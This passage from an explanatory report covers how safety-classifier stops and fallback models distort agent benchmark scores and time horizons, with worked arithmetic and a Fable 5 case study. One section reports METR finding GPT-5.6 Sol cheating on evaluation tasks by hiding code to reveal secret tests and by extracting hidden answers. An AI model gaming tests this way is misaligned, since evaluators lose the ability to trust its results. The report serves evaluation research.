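| True horizon | Stops count as failures | Stopped runs dropped | Stops count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 hours | 2.0 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 8 hours | 2.7 | 5.3 | No limit |
| 16 hours | 3.2 | 8.3 | No limit |

Dropping the stopped runs still gives too short a horizon, even though the classifier in this example fires at random. A successful run has to get past the classifier for the whole length of the task, while a failed run may end before the classifier would have fired. The classifier therefore removes a larger share of the runs that would have succeeded than of those that would have failed. If the agent never noticed its mistakes and always worked to the end, both kinds of run would be equally likely to be stopped,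 and dropping the stopped runs would give the correct horizon.

Counting stops as successes gives an upper bound on the time horizon only if stops are less common than failures. Otherwise, at least half of the runs that are stopped or fail count as successes, so the success rate never falls to 50%, however long the task. Stops can therefore leave the horizon much more uncertain than a benchmark score, whose upper bound can't exceed 100%.

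### Correcting a horizon for stops

If the stops are unrelated to how well the run is going, an evaluator can undo their effect. Let *S* be the stop half-life, the task length at which the classifier alone would stop half of all runs. With stops counted as failures,

1 / true horizon = 1 / measured horizon − 1 / *S*.

With a measured horizon of 2.67 hours and a stop half-life of 4 hours, the formula gives the correct 8 hours. The estimate becomes unreliable as the measured horizon approaches the stop half-life. A measured horizon of 3.6 hours implies a true horizon of 36 hours, while 3.8 hours implies 76, so a 12-minute measurement error would more than double the estimate.

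Rare stops also matter more as agents improve. If a classifier stops runs at a rate of one per 100 hours of task length, an agent with a true horizon of 8 hours has a measured horizon of 7.2 hours, a difference most evaluators would ignore. With the same classifier, an agent with a true horizon of 100 hours has a measured horizon of only 41 hours, less than half the true value.

Both calculations assume constant failure and stop rates. METR's method doesn't require a constant failure rate, and real classifiers probably don't stop runs at a constant rate, since they may fire mainly when an attack begins. The formulas are most useful for checking how large the effect could be. Logs that show when each run failed or was stopped would let the evaluator estimate the rates separately for short and long tasks.

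### When the horizon falls as ability grows

Stop rates may also rise with ability, because a stronger agent reaches the dangerous part of a task more often, or because its developer has given it stricter classifiers. The measured horizon falls whenever the stop rate rises by more than the failure rate drops. In this invented series, each model has twice the true horizon of the one before.

| Model | True horizon | Stop half-life | Measured horizon |
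|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Second | 8 hours | 3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Third | 16 hours | 2 hours | 1.8 hours |

The models' ability quadruples while their measured horizon falls by a third. An evaluator who saw only the last column would conclude that the models were getting worse. Evaluators should therefore publish the stop half-lives, or the share of runs stopped at each task length, alongside the horizon so that readers can see how the stops affect it.

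A trend line is especially vulnerable to stopped runs because a strong agent's horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, depends mostly on the longest tasks. Short tasks add little information, since the agent solves nearly all of them. Longer runs give the classifier more chances to fire, so the evaluator loses the most data near the horizon. At a stop rate of 0.173 an hour, the classifier would stop 16% of one-hour runs and 75% of eight-hour runs that didn't end for another reason.

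### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon

METR faced the same difficulty in June 2026, when cheating spoiled its runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

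| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Its task suite doesn't give reliable measurements anywhere near 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data, which explains why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of nearly six years of full-time work.

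A run in which the model cheats resembles a stopped run because nobody sees how an honest attempt would have gone. The model may have cheated because it couldn't do the task, or because cheating was quicker. Counting these runs as failures correctly measures how often the model completes the task within the rules, but it probably underestimates what the model could do honestly, since some of the runs would have succeeded without cheating. Counting them all as successes is too generous for most purposes, because an employer's project usually has no hidden answer to extract. Cheating does show some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but a test designed for that skill would measure it better.

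A developer can't switch off a model's tendency to cheat the way it can switch off a classifier, but an evaluator can close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might recover some honest attempts. The new runs would be most valuable on the long tasks where no usable attempts remain.

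METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. The benchmark scores are relevant evidence, provided that cheating hadn't inflated or lowered them too. The trend is weaker evidence, because the test was supposed to detect a model that had jumped ahead of the trend.

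## Reporting results and reading published scores

METR published all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the counting rule behind each, so readers could see how much the estimate depended on how METR counted cheating. Reports on stopped runs should likewise give the score under each counting rule, because a single score doesn't show how the evaluator counted those runs.

### What a report should contain

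| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Estimand | One sentence naming the model, tasks, limits, safeguards and what counts as success |
| System tested | Safeguard settings, fallback model, agent software, computing resources and test dates |
| Run counts | Runs planned, started, stopped and finished, for each kind of task |
| Stop times | Number of stops at the prompt, median turn of all stops, and progress before them |
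| Scores | The result with stops as failures, and with the fallback's work included |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest unsafeguarded capability that fit the results |
| Adjusted figure | The method, its assumptions and the effective sample size |

The evaluator should write down the estimand before the tests begin and say in the report that they did. Otherwise, readers can't rule out that the evaluator tried several counting rules and kept the one that gave the most welcome result.

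A description of the safeguards can be short. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It says in one sentence that the company tested proprietary models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The aim was to simulate what a motivated attacker could use. Readers can tell from that sentence that the index doesn't compare refusal training alone, since some of the proprietary models also had classifiers.

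The report should list the agent's computing resources because they can change a score as much as a safeguard does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that how the test machines are configured can shift agents' coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. An evaluator who gives the agent more memory in July than in June can't attribute a small change in its score to a new classifier.

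The run counts serve the same purpose as the flow chart in a drug trial report, which shows how many patients enrolled, how many left early and why, and how many reached the final measurement. The counts below are for an invented benchmark, Cairn, with one run on each of its 200 tasks.

| | Security tasks | Ordinary coding tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and started | 80 | 120 | 200 |
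| Stopped at the prompt | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Stopped later | 35 | 6 | 41 |
| Finished by the tested agent | 36 | 114 | 150 |
| Solved by the tested agent | 18 | 76 | 94 |
| Solved by the fallback after a stop | 11 | 4 | 15 |

The accompanying paragraph might read:

> The main quantity is the share of Cairn's 200 tasks that Agent X would solve by itself within 200 turns, with all classifiers off and its refusal training unchanged. Agent X attempted each task once through the public API on November 3–5, 2026, with the standard classifiers on and Agent W as the fallback. Classifiers stopped 50 of the 200 runs, at a median of turn 34. Agent X solved 94 tasks, or 47.0% with stops counted as failures. Including tasks solved with the fallback's help raises this to 54.5%. With the classifiers off, Agent X's share would be between 47.0% and 72.0%, or between 41% and 77% allowing for sampling error. Weighting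 finished runs by task type gives 60.0%, with an effective sample size of 132. This estimate assumes stopped runs would have succeeded as often as finished runs of the same type, and it is probably too low. Of the 65 security runs still going after turn 30, classifiers stopped 20 in the next ten turns. Twelve of those 20 had already triggered the target bug, compared with 15 of the other 45.

A reader who disagrees with the assumption can replace it. Assuming that 70% of the stopped security runs would have succeeded, instead of 50%, raises the estimate from 60.0% to 64.4%. A customer can ignore the estimate and use the 54.5%. Readers can also use the counts to calculate the score without the stopped runs, which is 94 of 150, or 62.7%.

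Publishing the logs would let readers check the counts as well. Kirgis and colleagues note that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs alongside results. They also want each log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision. Full transcripts of cyberattacks may be too dangerous to publish, but a file listing each run's task, stop turn, classifier category and result would be enough to recalculate every figure in the paragraph above except the bug counts.

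### Did Fable 5 get worse in July 2026?

Most published scores come with only a few of these items. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI evaluations as biologists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In one of Batalis's examples, treated cells contain less of a certain protein. The treatment may suppress production of the protein, or the cells may be breaking it down faster. The experiment measured only the amount of protein, so it can't show which explanation is right.

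A dispute over Fable 5 involved the same kind of ambiguity. The model returned from its suspension in July with a stricter cyber classifier, so its name now referred to a different system. Its debugging score on BridgeBench, a coding benchmark from the company BridgeMind, fell from 86.2 in June to 25.9 after its return. Some users concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model, but its ratings on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, hardly changed.

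In the July BridgeBench test, 9 of the 12 TypeScript debugging tasks went to the fallback model, and BridgeMind scored them as zero. The published score therefore measures how much debugging Fable 5 finishes by itself with its safeguards on. It can fall either because the model has become worse at debugging or because the classifiers stop it more often.

The stops are enough to explain the drop. If the score were the plain average of the 12 tasks, nine zeros would cap it at 25. The actual score was slightly higher, so BridgeBench must weight the tasks unequally or include others, but the 12 tasks still allow a rough calculation. The nine stopped tasks would have needed to average about 80 out of 100 to bring the July score to 86.2. That is slightly below the June average, so a model with unchanged ability could easily have reached it. The worst-case bounds for July are about 26 and 100.

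These bounds also fit a considerably weaker model. The three unaided tasks can't narrow them much, because even three successes in three attempts are compatible with a success rate as low as 29%.

Arena's ratings, by contrast, are close to the safeguarded outcome, averaged over everything people ask. Users bring their own questions and vote on the answers they get. If a classifier hands a request to Opus 4.8, users vote on Opus 4.8's answer, but the vote counts toward Fable 5's rating.

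Suppose Fable 5's own answers would win 60% of votes, Opus 4.8's would win 55%, and the classifiers divert 5% of Fable 5's requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's win rate then falls to 59.75%. On the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead, this lowers its rating by less than 2 points. If the diverted requests had returned no answer and lost every vote, the drop would have been about 21 points. Near-constant ratings therefore suggest that the classifiers stopped few of the requests on Arena, or that the fallback's answers were nearly as popular.

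The effect of blank answers also depends on how scores are combined. MemClaw's *PeerRank · Model Evaluation* (2026) covers a July test in which Fable 5 left six answers blank, and notes that a few very low scores lower a mean far more than an Elo rating. Elo counts only which answer wins, so a blank answer loses no more heavily than a decent answer that narrowly loses.

However, Arena's ratings are weak evidence that nothing changed. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Fable 5 only three days after its release, which left Arena little time to collect votes on the June version. Arena's separate leaderboard for agents would be more relevant to debugging. Arena (2026) describes it as measuring how far each model's results exceed the average model's on real tasks that users submit, with web search, files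 and a command line available. Fable 5 ranked first there in June, but Arena gave no new score when it announced the model's return.

The 19.3-point drop in debugging that Mercor measured falls between the two, because Mercor's score includes Opus 4.8's work on blocked prompts. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) put Fable 5 26 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the same debugging tasks in June. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the diverted runs as it does alone, and Fable 5 did as well as before on the rest, the new classifier must have diverted an additional share of

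19.3 / 26 = 74%.

That is almost exactly BridgeBench's 9 in 12. The match is partly luck, since with the sampling error in Mercor's scores the figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 100%, and Mercor didn't publish a count to check it against. But the match makes the simplest explanation more credible, which is that the classifier diverts about three quarters of debugging work. That would cut a score by around three quarters if diversions count as zero, and by much less if the score includes Opus 4.8's work.

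The BridgeBench and Arena results could therefore both be correct. A developer who debugged TypeScript with the fallback off lost most of Fable 5's usefulness for that work, while someone asking everyday questions would hardly have noticed a change. The accusation of weakening was about the model's ability without safeguards, which neither result measured. Mercor's unchanged scores on professional services tasks are better evidence of that ability.

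### Common errors and their signs

The same few mistakes account for many misleading scores, and a reader can often detect them without seeing the logs.

| Error | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|
| Crediting the tested model with the fallback's work | In areas the classifiers cover, the score is close to the fallback model's own, and the report gives no fallback rate |
| Silently dropping stopped runs | The number of scored runs is below the number planned, or differs between models |
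| Using a safeguarded score in a capability trend | The score moves on the date of a safeguard change, and only in the areas that the change affects |
| Applying an old classifier's stop rate to a new one | The stop count is older than the latest safeguard update |
| Resting an adjusted estimate on a handful of runs | The report gives no effective sample size, or changing one result would move the estimate by several points |

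If a model's score closely matches its fallback model's, the fallback may have produced many of the answers, but two models can also earn similar scores independently. The match is convincing evidence when the tested model is well ahead of its fallback on every other test. The reader can then ask for the fallback rate, which Vals AI and Artificial Analysis already publish.

Readers can use simple arithmetic to detect dropped runs. On Cairn, with one run on each of 200 tasks, every possible score is a multiple of half a percentage point. A published score of 62.7% is therefore impossible with 200 runs, but it fits 94 successes in 150. Averaging over repeated runs can also produce such scores, so the reader should first check how many attempts the agent had at each task.

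Comparing areas that the classifiers cover with areas that they don't can reveal the trend error. A chart of AI progress based only on Mercor's debugging scores for Fable 5 would show a collapse in July, but one based on the professional services scores would show almost no change. The error can also overstate a model's progress if its developer loosens a classifier between tests.

Stop rates go out of date quickly. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran it three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, software for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, compared with 57 for Fable 5, but they added that "it does security work now". An evaluator who corrected the new model's score with the old model's stop rate on security tasks would add successes for stops that no longer happen. The nearly equal totals show that safeguards may change without a visible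 change in the overall score.

For an adjusted estimate, it helps to check how many finished runs represent the stopped ones. In the worked example on reweighting, five security runs represented 60. Reporting such an estimate to a tenth of a percentage point, with no uncertainty interval, implies far more precision than five runs can provide.

If a report omits the fallback rate and the safeguard settings, and the classifiers cover the subject of the test, its score shows only that this system got this result on that date. A high score may be partly due to the fallback, and a low one may be due to stopped runs. These omissions matter little in subjects where the classifiers rarely trigger.

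### What published guidance covers

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety evaluations, which it defines as tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It separates these from tests of specific capabilities. A block normally counts as a success in a safety evaluation, because refusing a harmful request is the right answer, but in a capability evaluation it leaves unknown whether the model could have completed the task. Readers therefore shouldn't treat a good result on a safety evaluation as evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

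The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has guidance closer to capability testing, but much of it is still in draft. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. Comments from Princeton University describe the draft as focused on measuring model capabilities, with defining clear evaluation objectives as its first practice. An evaluator who follows that practice has to decide much of what an estimand specifies. NIST doesn't mention refusals or safeguard stops in its announcement, and it acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

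The draft came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because US agencies now use "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until February 22 on another draft, SP 2400-801. Uplift trials need a rule for stops as much as benchmarks do. If a classifier blocks a participant's model halfway through a task, the participant may carry on unaided, and the result understates how much the unblocked model would have helped.

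CAISSI also worked with two US security agencies on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. They include collecting and retaining evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and telling affected parties, the government and the public. An evaluator who keeps such evidence will have many of the records needed to count classifier stops, but the practices don't cover how to score an interrupted run.

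A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, has the clearest gap. It explicitly excludes tests of agents, automated tests of refusals and the interpretation of results, which make up most of the problem of a stopped agent run. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST's AI 800-2, for the additional difficulties of testing agents.
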